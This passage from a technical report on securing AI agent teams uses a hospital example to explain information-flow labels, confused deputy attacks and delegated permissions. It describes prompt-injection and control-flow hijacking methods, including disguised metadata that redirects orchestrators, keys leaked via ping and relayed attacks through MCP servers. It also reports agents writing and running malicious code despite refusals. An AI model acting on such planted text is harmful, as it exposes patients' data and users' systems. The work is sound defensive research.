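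$$d_1 =_L d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{run}(d_1) =_L \mathrm{run}(d_2),$$

so nobody who sees only public data can tell the two runs apart. Suppose the orchestrator contacts a dialysis centre only when the patient has kidney failure. Its message may contain nothing but a request for opening hours, yet sending it reveals the diagnosis. Computer scientists call this an implicit flow.

Costa and colleagues consider noninterference too strict for agents because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after an agent has used a tool that may read secrets. Their system instead guarantees explicit secrecy, which means that the public effects of any fixed sequence of steps do not depend on secret values, although the choice of steps still can. Girrens and Wang partly close this gap by giving every step inside an "if" the label of the data that the condition tested.

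### A blocked message to the insurer

Suppose the orchestrator reads the patient's record, with label $(T, H)$, and then a web page about the proposed drug, with label $(U, L)$. Its context, meaning everything the model has in front of it, now has the label

$$(T, H) \sqcup (U, L) = (U, H).$$

Whatever the model writes next also gets the label $(U, H)$, because nobody can tell which input shaped which word. The orchestrator then proposes to send the insurer a claim, and the message fails two checks. Sending a claim has consequences, so the hospital's policy requires a trusted context, and this one is untrusted. The context is also secret, and the insurer is not cleared for the hospital's secrets.

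Failing both checks matters because some policies require an agent to pass only one. The policy in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent send data out if the context is trusted *or* the recipients may read the data. Under this policy, an orchestrator that had read only the record could send the claim, since no stranger's text could have prompted it. Once it has also read the web page, it meets neither condition and cannot send the claim.

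The check doesn't assess whether the page was harmful, so persuasive wording can't change the result, but the check also blocks honest claims.

Two levels of secrecy are too coarse for a hospital that shares different facts with different parties. Costa and colleagues describe a richer version in which the secrecy label is the set of parties who may read the data. The join is then the intersection, because only someone entitled to read both ingredients may read the mixture. Under the patient's signed form, the hospital and the insurer may read his diagnosis. Only the hospital may read the psychiatric note. A text that draws on both has the label

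$$\{\text{hospital}, \text{insurer}\} \cap \{\text{hospital}\} = \{\text{hospital}\},$$

so a single sentence from the note keeps the whole text inside the hospital. The same calculation separates the insurer from the laboratory. A message that mixes facts meant only for the insurer with facts meant only for the laboratory can go to neither.

The label applies to the context as well as to the message. Once the orchestrator has read both sets of facts, everything it writes has the label $\{\text{hospital}\}$, and it can no longer write to either party. The designs that follow are mostly meant to prevent this by keeping restricted data out of the context.

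### FIDES hides what the planner need not read

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, separates choosing the next step from reading the data. The planner is the part that asks a language model which tool to use next. An ordinary program sits between the planner and the tools, tracks the labels and enforces the policy. If the clinician asks for a literature search and then an appointment, it works as follows:

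1. The clinician's request starts the context, which is trusted.
2. The planner asks for a web search. The program checks the call against the policy and runs it.
3. The result comes back with the label "untrusted". Adding it would make the context more restricted, so the program stores the text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. Results that would not raise the label go to the planner in full.
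4. If the planner only has to pass the text on, it uses the name, as in "send result 1 to the drafting agent". The program inserts the text when it makes the call. The policy can require that trusted data determined the tool and the recipient, but allow an untrusted message.
5. If the planner needs a fact from the text, it puts a question to a second, quarantined model that has no tools. The planner fixes the form of the answer beforehand, for example yes or no, or one of five drug names, and the software prevents any other output.
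6. If that isn't enough, the planner can open the variable. This raises the label of the context, and the program may then block later calls.

The check in step 2 runs before every tool call. FIDES treats the user's request as public by default. A hospital would have to change this default because the request names a patient.

The typed answers in step 5 work because a short answer leaves little room for an attack. Costa and colleagues add the answer's type to its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject an untrusted paragraph. If a web page has hijacked the quarantined model, the attacker can change a "yes" to a "no" but can't add a recipient or redirect an appointment. Limiting the attacker's choices doesn't limit the damage, since a false "no" to "Does this drug harm the kidneys?" could still kill the patient.

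A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, but twenty such answers have $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible combinations, enough to single out one record among about a million. Someone could learn a full record number by getting twenty answers released, one for each binary digit. The labels don't show how many answers have been released, because the join of two yes-or-no types is again a yes-or-no type. The hospital would need a separate limit on the number of answers.

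### CaMeL writes the whole plan first

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, also uses a quarantined model but commits to a plan earlier:

1. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a program for the whole task.
2. An interpreter runs the program. Tool results stay in the program's variables, and the privileged model never sees them.
3. Where the program has to make sense of untrusted text, the quarantined model extracts the required value. It can't change the program.
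4. Each value carries a record of its sources and of who may receive it. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares these records with that tool's policy.

According to Girrens and Wang, policies for individual tools can express finer rules than a simple comparison of labels, but the protection then depends on someone writing each policy correctly.

CaMeL generates code first and runs it afterwards, while the FIDES planner chooses one call at a time and can decide to look at a result before choosing the next. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes both systems as generating code first, which is accurate only for CaMeL. A CaMeL plan could search for evidence on three drugs and pass the findings to the clinician. It couldn't carry out "do what the referral letter asks", because nobody knows which tools are needed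 until someone has read the letter.

### What the protection costs

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 simulated office, messaging, banking and travel tasks in which tool results can contain planted instructions. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in the benchmark. Without the policy checks, attacks succeeded against it as they did against the other planners, so hiding text in variables wasn't enough by itself. The policies forbid the kinds of action that the attacks need, so the perfect score shows only that FIDES enforces its rules, not whether a hospital would write the right ones.

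With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with the reasoning model o1. With the checks off, its extra machinery reduced the number of tasks completed by 6.3%. Microsoft (2026) announced in May that FIDES would ship with its Agent Framework as an experimental feature.

In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) reran CaMeL with four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, on AgentDojo's 21 messaging tasks. CaMeL completed 13 to 17 tasks without its policies, but only 4 to 6 with them. It resisted all 105 combinations of task and attack either way. On this evidence, the policies blocked many legitimate tasks without preventing any attacks, because the models no longer followed the benchmark's standard injections.

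The policies can still be useful, since attackers don't have to use standard injections. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated the worst case on their own system, ELBA. Whenever an agent came across a planted instruction, the test replaced the agent's task with the attacker's text, as if the injection had worked perfectly. They did 735 such runs with each model.

| Model | Attacks resisted, no policy | Attacks resisted, policy | Tasks completed, no policy | Tasks completed, policy |
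|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 57.8% | 100% | 71.2% | 47.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 62.6% | 100% | 75.8% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.5% | 100% | 75.9% | 46.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 73.5% | 100% | 67.2% | 40.0% |

Even a completely hijacked agent could not carry out the attack when the policy was in force. This is much better evidence for labels than a benchmark that the models pass without them. Enforcing the policy lowered the task completion rate by 23 to 33 percentage points.

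### Labels for subagents

The quarantined model in CaMeL has no tools, which is safe but of little use to a hospital whose literature agent has to search the web. ELBA's approach suits a team better. Agents write short programs in Haskell, and an established library called LIO tracks the labels. An agent can start a subagent in a separate compartment with its own label. The subagent may use tools, but its label rises as it reads untrusted text, and the library then blocks any call that requires more trust. The subagent returns a sealed result, and the agent that started it keeps its old label unless it opens the result.

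In the hospital, the orchestrator would start the literature agent in such a compartment. A malicious web page could hijack the agent but couldn't make it cancel an appointment, even if the hospital had carelessly given it the calendar tool. The orchestrator could forward the sealed summary to the drafting agent and still be trusted enough to book a treatment slot. A subagent can also start its own subagents, under rules that are at least as strict.

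With policies on, ELBA completed 8 to 10 of the 21 messaging tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL. This advantage could partly be luck because there were so few tasks, but it was clearer over the 105 combinations of a task and an attack. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of letting subagents use tools, because the two systems also enforce different policies. ELBA took about three times as long to run, mostly because it calls the model again after reading data.

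### Labels that last from one day to the next

The poisoned invoice shows why labels have to be stored in memory with the data. Girrens and Wang's proposed system, SPA, stores each result's value with its label and a short description of what it represents. On Tuesday the planner can use the description "Acme invoice" to write a plan, but it never sees the account number or anything else on the invoice. When the plan retrieves the value, it also gets the original label, so a payment tool that requires trusted data would refuse the account number.

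Like CaMeL, SPA writes its whole plan before any tool runs. A checker then follows the labels through the plan before execution starts. If any step would break a rule, SPA rejects the plan without retrying. Retries could let the planner alter an unsafe plan little by little until it passed.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo and on a version they made by splitting its tasks into conversations of two to five requests. In the original version, turning on the label checks reduced successful attacks from 0.4% to zero, but tasks completed without an attack fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. In the conversations, attacks fell from 0.3% to 0.2% and completed tasks from 62.5% to 35.3%. (At least two of the remaining "successes" were scoring errors, in which the checker had already rejected the plan.)

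Planning first had evidently provided most of the protection already. The label checks prevented four successful attacks out of 949 and nearly halved the number of completed tasks. However, the attacks consisted of planted instructions, which a fixed plan already resists. Labels matter more against planted values such as the account number, and Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their test hardly covers delayed attacks. They attribute the drop in completed tasks mainly to legitimate tasks that need outside data for an important action, such as paying an honest invoice.

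### Label creep

Joins only make labels more restrictive. In a long task, secret and untrusted labels spread from one agent to the next until the checks block useful work. This is called label creep, and its speed depends partly on how the agents pass messages.

In the hospital example, the agents make four tool calls. The records agent reads the patient's file, and the scheduling agent uses the result to book a slot. The literature agent then runs a general web search, and the drafting agent writes up the results.

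| Call | Direct links | Hub that remembers labels |
|---|---|---|
| Records agent reads the file | Secret | Secret |
| Scheduling agent books the slot | Secret | Secret |
| Literature agent searches the web | Public | Public |
| Drafting agent writes up the search | Public | Secret |
| Share of calls that are secret | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

With direct links, the secret record and the search result travel separately. A hub has to relay both. The hub is labelled secret once it relays the record, so the search result it relays next is labelled secret too, although it contains nothing about the patient.

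The order of the calls also matters. If the search came first, the hub would still be public when it relayed the result, and only two calls would be secret. The example also assumes that the hub can start the search without passing on any information it holds. A real orchestrator would write the search request after reading the record, which would make the search secret too. The program would then have to block the search, because the query goes to public websites. The hospital could do its public searches first, but the most useful search depends on the patient's history.

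Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this effect on a large scale. They generated 1,000 random tasks of 20 tool calls, in which some calls need the results of others, and distributed the calls among five agents. They marked some calls as sources of secret data and ran each task in many possible orders. Agents remembered every label they met. The measure of lost usefulness for a task $\tau$ on a network $G$ was

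$$\mathcal{L}(\tau, G) = \frac{\text{secret tool calls}}{\text{all tool calls}}.$$

Part of this loss is unavoidable because some calls need secret data. Gregory and colleagues therefore subtracted the loss on an ideal network for the task, which has direct links exactly where one agent needs another's result. In the four-call example, direct links give a loss of 50% and the hub gives 75%, so the avoidable part is 25 percentage points.

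The simulated differences were much smaller. With four secret sources among the 20 calls, the avoidable loss was about 5 percentage points for a star, 4 for a hierarchy (a tree of managers) and 3 for a ring. A mesh had none, since every agent can reach every other directly. Gregory and colleagues also tried five random networks. Across the nine fixed networks, loss almost always fell as density (the share of possible links that exist) rose, with a rank correlation of −0.96. Loss also tended to be higher when the average route between agents was longer.

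Nine networks are few, and dense networks also have short routes, so the correlation can't establish which property matters. The paper recommends sparse random networks that come close to a mesh with 70% fewer links, but the network it simulated had 70% of the mesh's links, a saving of only 30%. The 70% saving is what the random process would be expected to give before discarding networks that leave an agent unconnected.

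Spreading the same work over more agents reduced the loss, because each agent's memory held less. But a mesh of 20 agents has 190 links to monitor, compared with 10 for five agents. Giving all the secret tools to a few agents reduced the loss on every network, which supports the hospital's decision to have one records agent.

The simulation used no language model, so it contains no misunderstandings or unnecessary messages. It also has no way to lower a label. It counts every secret call as a loss, although the records agent is supposed to read secret files and the hospital loses nothing when it does. The results measure how far labels spread, which is only a rough guide to how much work a policy would block. For a star, hidden variables look like a better remedy than extra links, because an orchestrator that relays a sealed result without reading it does not need to take on the label.

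### Who may lower a label

Any arrangement of agents needs some exceptions to the label rules. The hospital has to send the insurer some secret facts, which requires declassification, a controlled decision to lower the secrecy label of a piece of information. It also has to act on a genetic result from outside, which requires endorsement, a controlled decision to treat untrusted information as trusted.

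Someone with authority over the data or the action should make these decisions, and untrusted text must not influence them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes an authorised user, an administrator or the application's developer responsible for the policy, and doesn't allow outside content to widen permissions by itself. The insurer's agent can therefore ask for a release but can't grant one. The orchestrator shouldn't grant one on its own judgement after reading a web page either, because the page may have influenced that judgement. Declassification is called robust if untrusted data can't trigger it.

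The patient authorised the release for the claim by signing the form, and the hospital can write the form's terms into the policy. The clinician would decide on any release those terms don't cover. For the genetic result, the hospital could endorse a fixed set of fields once it has verified the sender, while any free-text comment from the laboratory stays untrusted. Verifying the sender isn't enough to justify the endorsement, because a valid signature shows only that the result came from the laboratory, which may still have mixed up two samples.

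A person can endorse data once instead of approving every action that follows from it. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an untrusted email that contains ten tasks for the agent. The agent would normally have to request approval ten times after reading it, but if the user endorses the email, one request is enough. Their agent, Prudentia, adds this option to FIDES and gives the planner the labels and policies that apply, so that it can avoid opening variables unnecessarily. On AgentDojo, Prudentia reduced human decisions by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES, and completed up to 9% more tasks with no human help.

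Kolluri and colleagues also use these counts to defend label-based systems against the criticism that they limit agents too much. Earlier studies found that such defences reduced completed tasks by up to 30%. Those studies compared a protected agent that gets no human help with an unprotected agent that, in practice, would need a person to approve its important actions. Even a basic label system reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5, without reducing the number of completed tasks.

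These are counts from harmless runs in which a simulated user agrees to everything. They don't show whether a real user would notice an eleventh task that an attacker had added to the email. Ten separate approvals would each show the user an action, whereas one endorsement covers the whole text, including any line the user skipped. (How well people handle such requests is a separate problem.)

Prudentia has no matching option for declassification. Kolluri and colleagues left it out because the decision to release private data depends so much on the situation that a person should approve each message. That seems right for the hospital, where it is sensible to let a diagnosis go to the insurer for a particular claim but hardly ever sensible to declare the diagnosis no longer secret.

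Another option is to let a model decide what to release, but isolate it. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) found that agents with careful privacy instructions still leaked private information when a request for it didn't look like a request. In one attack, someone invites the agent to fill in its part of a shared document, and the agent treats this as ordinary teamwork. In another, the attacker mixes real and invented records, asks the agent to tidy them up, and identifies the real ones by which records it refuses to delete.

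The FlowSeal system intercepts every attempt to write or share. A separate model, without access to the conversation, compares the proposed text with the protected records. Leaks in the shared-document attack fell from 52.2% to 0.5%. Across all tests, FlowSeal leaked at most 3.3% of protected items and completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. Interception is guaranteed, but the comparison relies on a model's judgement, which can be wrong. The tests did not include prompt injection.

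### The case for enforcement outside the model

FIDES, CaMeL and their successors all rest on a general argument about where security should come from. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes it roughly as follows:

1. Training helps a language model to tell instructions from data, but persistent attackers have kept finding ways around it.
2. A second model that guards the first can be fooled by the same means.
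3. Operating systems have long faced a similar problem with programs they can't trust. They let a program request an action, and a separate component, the reference monitor, permits or refuses it.
4. An agent's model should therefore count as untrusted. It can propose any action, but a deterministic monitor should check each one against an explicit policy.

Christodorescu and colleagues explain why a very good model isn't an adequate monitor. If it correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker can look for the remaining 1%. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$. People can also read an explicit policy, test it against a specification, and tighten it without undoing earlier protections, whereas retraining a model offers no such assurance.

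As evidence, the position paper analyses eleven real attacks on agents and classifies them all as failures of information flow. In one, text hidden in a code file led Claude Code to read secret keys and send them out with the `ping` command. Most commands that could contact unknown addresses needed the user's approval, but `ping` did not. If the keys had carried a label, a monitor could have stopped Claude Code from sending them, however the attack was worded.

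Labels would have prevented this attack only if the monitor knew that `ping` sends data out, and whoever exempted the command from approval might have exempted it from the label check too. The researchers chose the cases and classified them afterwards, so "eleven out of eleven" is not an estimate of how many attacks labels would prevent.

A more basic objection is that nobody can yet track information precisely through a language model. In an ordinary program, an analyst can often show that an output depends on one input and not on another. A model mixes all its inputs, so the only safe assumption is that its output depends on everything it has read. The position paper accepts this and calls the result label explosion, in which every piece of data ends up with every label.

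Researchers are trying to make the labels more precise. Their ideas include measuring how much information about an input the output contains, removing an input to see whether the agent's behaviour changes, and tracing the input's influence inside the model. Costa and colleagues mention a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that identifies the messages that influenced an answer and generates the answer again from those messages alone, so the new answer needs only their labels. FIDES does not use this method and takes the cautious join of all the messages' labels.

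The objection limits the usefulness of labels more than their safety. If the labels and the policy are right, a join that is too cautious blocks harmless messages but doesn't let a forbidden one through. Zhou and colleagues suggest using such a system as a first filter that allows whatever it can show to be safe and refers the rest to a person. The hospital could then let routine bookings run unattended and send doubtful claims to the clinician.

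The requirement that labels and policies be correct is harder to satisfy. Someone has to decide which data are secret, which sources to trust and which tools have consequences. A monitor cannot enforce "Do not share sensitive data" until someone defines "sensitive". A language model can translate such sentences into formal rules, but no method yet guarantees that the translation is right. The monitor must also control every route data can leave by, including shared services that nobody thought of as a connection.

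Most of these systems also assume an honest user. The request from the employee who wanted to expose his neighbour's medication would start with a trusted label because it came from a valid login. Secrecy labels could still stop the letter to the neighbour's employer, who is not a permitted reader. They would not stop the employee from reading the answer himself if the hospital's policy lists all staff as permitted readers.

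Information labelled as trusted can still be wrong. If a nurse types the wrong kidney value into the record, the value is labelled trusted and secret, and it passes every check on its way into the treatment plan.

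## Delegated authority and its misuse

The hospital's records agent can open every patient's file, but the clinician may see only her own patients' files. If she asks for another patient's file, the agent can still fetch it. The labels described in the previous section record where data came from and where it may go, but the hospital also needs to know whose authority an agent is using when it acts.

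### Who is calling, and for whom

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines whether that party may do what it asks. In delegation, one party gives another a task and some authority to carry it out. A complete record of a delegation would show whose authority the agent is using, for what purpose and until when.

Suppose the scheduling agent sends the hospital's calendar a request to cancel an appointment. The calendar checks that the request comes from the scheduling agent and that this agent is allowed to cancel appointments. Both checks succeed even if nobody wanted the appointment cancelled.

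Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources on this problem in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. They arrange the parties in five layers: the person, the organisation that runs the system, the orchestrator, the other agents, and the tools. They call all five "principals", a wider use of the word than usual. Legitimate authority starts with the person and should only narrow as it passes down the layers. The organisation can narrow it, for example, by forbidding something the clinician asks for.

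A tool can need protection and also be a source of untrusted text. A calendar, for example, needs protection against false cancellations, but its entries may contain notes that an outsider wrote. Surapani and colleagues therefore keep two graphs, one of who gave authority to whom and one of where content came from. A decision about a tool call needs both, because the first shows what authority is available and the second shows whether the text that prompted the call came from someone entitled to use it. On this view, prompt injection bypasses authorisation because an outsider's text triggers actions under the user's authority.

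### The compiler that overwrote the bills

This kind of failure is much older than AI agents. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers using its compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, could name a file for debugging notes. The compiler also kept usage statistics, so Tymshare had given it permission to write in the directory that held the statistics file. The billing file was in the same directory. When one user named the billing file as the destination for his debugging notes, the compiler overwrote it.

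A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. In one example, the operating system checked only whether a compiler had permission to write to the billing file.

Hardy shows why the obvious repairs fail. The compiler cannot refuse all files in other directories, because users often have good reasons to name one. Checking for the billing file's name would leave other sensitive files unprotected. The company added a way for the compiler to specify whether each request used its own authority or the user's, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the system also controlled access to things other than files.

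His solution is a capability, which both identifies a thing and grants permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging notes. A user without access to the billing file could not supply a capability for it, even if he knew the file's name.

Like the compiler, the records agent has access to all files and serves people who don't, so an employee could use it to read his neighbour's file. If the system used capabilities, the agent could open only the files that someone entitled to them had given it access to for the task.

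Capabilities help less with a language model than with a compiler. Hardy's compiler always used the statistics file for statistics because its code fixed that use. A model's use of a capability depends on the text it is given each time, so a planted sentence can change that use. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) formally defines freedom from confused deputy attacks and relates it to the integrity of information flow, which trust labels protect. Agents should have both capabilities and trust labels, since a capability limits what a hijacked agent can reach and a trust label can stop the hijacking text from triggering a call.

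### How a read-only limit disappears

In a team, a limit that a person sets can get lost before it reaches the tool it should restrict. Suppose the clinician wants to know whether a Thursday treatment slot clashes with the patient's dialysis.

| Step | The request | What the recipient's own access allows |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician to orchestrator | Check Thursday's slot for a clash with dialysis, but change nothing | Assigning work to any of the hospital's agents |
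| Orchestrator to scheduling agent | Sort out whether Thursday's slot clashes with dialysis | Reading, booking and cancelling for every patient |
| Scheduling agent to calendar | Cancel Thursday's slot | Changing any entry |

The orchestrator drops the words "change nothing" when it rephrases the task at the second step. But the limit was already weak at the first step, because it was only an instruction to a model. If the orchestrator had passed the instruction on, the scheduling agent would probably have followed it. The calendar would still have accepted a cancellation, because it checks the scheduling agent's general access, not the clinician's request.

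Nobody attacked the team in this example. An attacker could get the same result more reliably by claiming in the calendar entry that staff must cancel any slot that clashes.

The fix is to turn the clinician's limit into a permission that is passed along with the task. It would let the holder read one patient's appointments, and the calendar would check the permission instead of the scheduling agent's general access.

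### Reports that redirect the orchestrator

The orchestrator can also become a confused deputy, although it never reads the attacker's file or web page itself. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) demonstrates this on AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building agent teams, with as few changes to the default settings as possible. The AutoGen tests covered three ways of choosing the next agent: a fixed rotation, an orchestrator that chooses, and an orchestrator that also keeps a ledger of the task's progress.

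All the agents were honest, and the user was the victim. The attacker controlled only material that the team opened, such as a web page, an email attachment, an image or a recording. An attack counted as successful if the team ran the attacker's code or gave away the user's data.

A malicious web page got the systems to run harmful code 45% to 64% of the time, averaged across models. The rate was 100% for some combinations of model and orchestrator. Prompt injections from earlier research almost never achieved this.

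Triedman and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing two kinds of information that agents exchange. Data is the content the user wants, such as the text of a document. Metadata is information about the work itself, such as error messages and progress reports. An orchestrator must use metadata to decide which agent should act next, because a team that ignored error messages would get stuck at the first file it couldn't open.

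The attacker places text in a file and disguises it as metadata. The text describes an obstacle and presents a harmful action as the way to overcome it. The agent that opens the file reports this in good faith as the result of its work. The orchestrator receives the report from a member of its own team, with no sign that an outsider wrote the text, and assigns the harmful action to an agent that can perform it. That agent receives the assignment as an ordinary instruction from its orchestrator.

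If agent $A_k$ is the one that reads the poisoned document $d'$, the sequence of actions becomes

$$A_1 \to \dots \to A_k(d') \to \underbrace{B_1 \to \dots \to B_m}_{\text{chosen by the attacker}}.$$

The user wanted everything up to $A_k$. Triedman and colleagues call the change of course control-flow hijacking and classify it as a confused deputy problem.

Refusals by individual agents did not reliably stop the attack. In one AutoGen run, the code-writing agent refused to produce anything malicious. The file-reading agent then wrote a dangerous program itself, with a comment warning against running it, and a third agent ran it. In a CrewAI run, the orchestrator recognised that the file might be unsafe and decided to read it safely. It created a dummy file and read that, noticed that this wasn't what the user had asked for, then went back to the original file and ran its code.

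The comparison with ordinary prompt injection is less clear-cut than it looks, because Triedman and colleagues wrote their attack for teams with an agent that can run code, whereas the earlier attacks came from other research. Their result shows that resistance to familiar injections is weak evidence that a team is safe. It doesn't show that hijacking is fundamentally different from prompt injection, because the attack still consists of text that an agent reads and wrongly acts on.

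Later tests with newer models suggest that reports from other agents remain a weak point. Claude Opus 5 was much easier to fool with a forged note when a weaker model read the files for it. In WeClawArena, forged approvals and similar attacks on authority worked more often than the average attack. These tests used different attacks from the 2025 tests, so they can't show whether the 2025 rates still apply.

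### Requests relayed through connection protocols

Agents increasingly use tools through shared protocols, so the confused deputy may be software from another company. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, lets an agent use tools offered by a separate program called an MCP server. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public MCP repositories by February 2026.

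In October 2026, Stanciuc reported in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that five organisations had fixed the same type of flaw in their servers: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher who also publishes as Syed, had reported all five flaws.

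Server-side request forgery is a flaw in which a server accepts a web address from an agent and contacts it without checking where it leads. The server often runs inside an organisation's network, so anyone who steers the agent can use the server to reach machines that outsiders can't reach directly. Hardy's compiler likewise used a file name without checking which file it referred to.

JPMorgan's server had two tools that fetched content. According to the researcher, one checked addresses against a list of permitted sites, but the other fetched any address it received. He had argued in May that the flaw was structural and predicted that teams with no shared code would all produce it. Five cases from unrelated organisations fit that prediction, but he was looking for this flaw, and the reports don't show how many servers he found without it.

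Google has confirmed its own case, and its description appears in NIST's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. The server followed redirects without checking the final address, so an attacker or a malicious prompt could send it to internal systems. Google rated the flaw 8.0 out of 10, and the entry has no separate rating from NIST.

The researcher's larger claim is that an attacker can move from one protocol to the next by having agents pass an instruction along. He calls this protocol pivoting. His own account is Syed (2026), *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, a draft submitted in June to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The attack has four steps:

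1. An agent that uses MCP reads content with a planted instruction.
2. The instruction causes the agent to use a tool on an internal service.
3. The agent delegates a task to a second agent through A2A, a protocol for communication between agents. The second agent gives the task the trust it has in the first.
4. The second agent negotiates with an outside service under the first agent's identity.

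At the third step, an agent may carry out a request it would have refused from an unknown sender, because the request came from an agent it works with. The draft leaves the whole pattern for further analysis and reports no test of the four steps together. Syed tested his detection tool only on servers set up for the test, and the tool checks individual servers for flaws.

Press coverage went further. *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* ("AI agents can pass malicious commands to each other through MCP"), on the Russian technology site iXBT, says such relayed attacks were demonstrated on systems connected with Google, JPMorgan, the security company Rapid7 and others. Google's description of the flaw in its own product doesn't support that claim, since an attacker could exploit the flaw through one agent and one server. The article gives Rapid7's flaw a severity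 of only 2.7 out of 10 and says the company fixed it in September.

Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec objects in the same article that protocol pivoting is essentially a form of prompt injection. He seems right about how it starts, because nothing happens without the planted instruction. His description leaves out the misplaced trust at the third step, which is the confused deputy problem that Hardy named. On the published evidence, protocol pivoting combines these two known problems, and it is better documented as a danger in principle than as an attack carried out from start to finish, though the flaws in the servers are real.

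A hospital can't leave these problems to the protocol. Kale (2026), a developer of agent systems, argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the July 2026 revision of MCP moved security enforcement from the protocol to the services and developers that use it. Many of them are behind on fixes. In November, Matthews (2026) reported in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that the firm Alt Security had found dozens of vulnerabilities in MCP-based software. Five that the firm had made public had fixes, but the firm said many of the others were still waiting for one.

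### Permissions that can only shrink

Surapani and colleagues require delegated authority to shrink or stay the same at each handover. Let $S_0$ be the set of actions the clinician delegates, and $G_i$ the set that the sender tries to pass on at handover $i$. The recipient then gets

$$S_i = S_{i-1} \cap G_i, \qquad \text{so} \qquad S_0 \supseteq S_1 \supseteq \dots \supseteq S_n.$$

In the dialysis example, $S_0$ contains only "read this patient's appointments". Even if the orchestrator carelessly passes on "read, book and cancel", the intersection is still "read". The scheduling agent can no longer use its general access to the calendar, because the calendar accepts only permissions that come with a task.

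The same rule protects the neighbour's file. The employee cannot delegate access he doesn't have, so $S_0$ doesn't include the file, and no agent further down the chain can add it. This assumes the hospital hasn't given all staff access to all files.

The clinician's sentence still has to be translated into $S_0$. If the orchestrator does this, a hijacked orchestrator could include in $S_0$ everything the clinician is allowed to do. It is safer to define a fixed set of permissions for each common type of task and have an ordinary program issue them when she starts the task. A request for a treatment plan might carry permission to read one file, book one slot and send one claim. She would have to choose the permissions herself for unusual tasks that fit none of these types.

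### Credentials that expire

A credential is something an agent presents to prove its identity or permission, such as a password or a token. Many tokens work for anyone who holds them, so a thief can use one without knowing a password. If a credential works only for one task and expires when the task ends, a thief can do much less with it.

*MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) summarises the German web host Mittwald's own report of an attack on its MCP server. Customers could connect their AI assistants to the server to manage their hosting. An attacker exploited a weakness in the server to obtain session tokens, which keep a user logged in without a password, and broke into 56 projects.

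Shorter-lived tokens would have given the attacker less time, and narrower ones would have reduced what he could do with each, but neither would have repaired the server. An attacker who can still read the server's tokens can take the next one when one expires, so expiry helps most when someone copies a credential and uses it later.

Expiry can also cause problems in long tasks. If the insurer takes three days to answer, the orchestrator's permission to send a claim may have expired by the time it needs to correct one. The hospital would then have to renew the permission. The renewal should go back to the clinician or to a program that checks whether the task is still open, because an agent that can renew its own permission effectively has it permanently.

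### Separate identities and a final check

If the hospital's five agents share one account, the calendar can't distinguish the scheduling agent from the literature agent. A hijacked literature agent could then cancel appointments, and the log would show only that the hospital had done it. If each agent has its own identity, the calendar can refuse every request from the literature agent. The hospital can also block one compromised agent without stopping the other four.

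Separate identities don't help much if the calendar sees only the last caller. The scheduling agent may be exactly who it claims to be and still act on a request that the orchestrator had no authority to make. The calendar, or a program placed in front of it, should therefore check the whole chain before it acts. If each handover is digitally signed, the calendar can detect whether anyone altered an earlier permission. It then permits action $a$ at time $t$ only if all signatures are valid and

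$$a \in S_n \quad \text{and} \quad t < \min(e_0, \dots, e_n),$$

where $e_i$ is the time at which permission $i$ expires. The shortest-lived permission limits the whole chain.

Surapani and colleagues want this check at every tool call, because a credential granted at the start of a task does not establish whether a particular later action is authorised. They judge that few documented deployments reliably let an organisation trace each important action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and let the person contest it afterwards. They identify the lack of enforcement at each call as one of the two main gaps.

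Older software is a likely obstacle. A calendar that accepts only a user name and password can't check a chain of permissions. The hospital would need a gateway that holds the password and checks the chain, and would have to block every other route to the calendar.

The other gap is that checking each chain separately does not limit the total number of requests. A clerk on a large ward may be entitled to request an extract from any of its patients' files. If he requests all of them, one task at a time, every chain is valid and he ends up with a copy of the ward's records. To notice this, the hospital would have to count requests across tasks and set a limit in advance.

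### What remains possible in the hospital

Each remedy stops a different misuse in the hospital, and two of the cases below get past all of them.

| Attempt | What stops it |
|---|---|
| An employee asks for his neighbour's file | Shrinking permissions, since he has no access to pass on |
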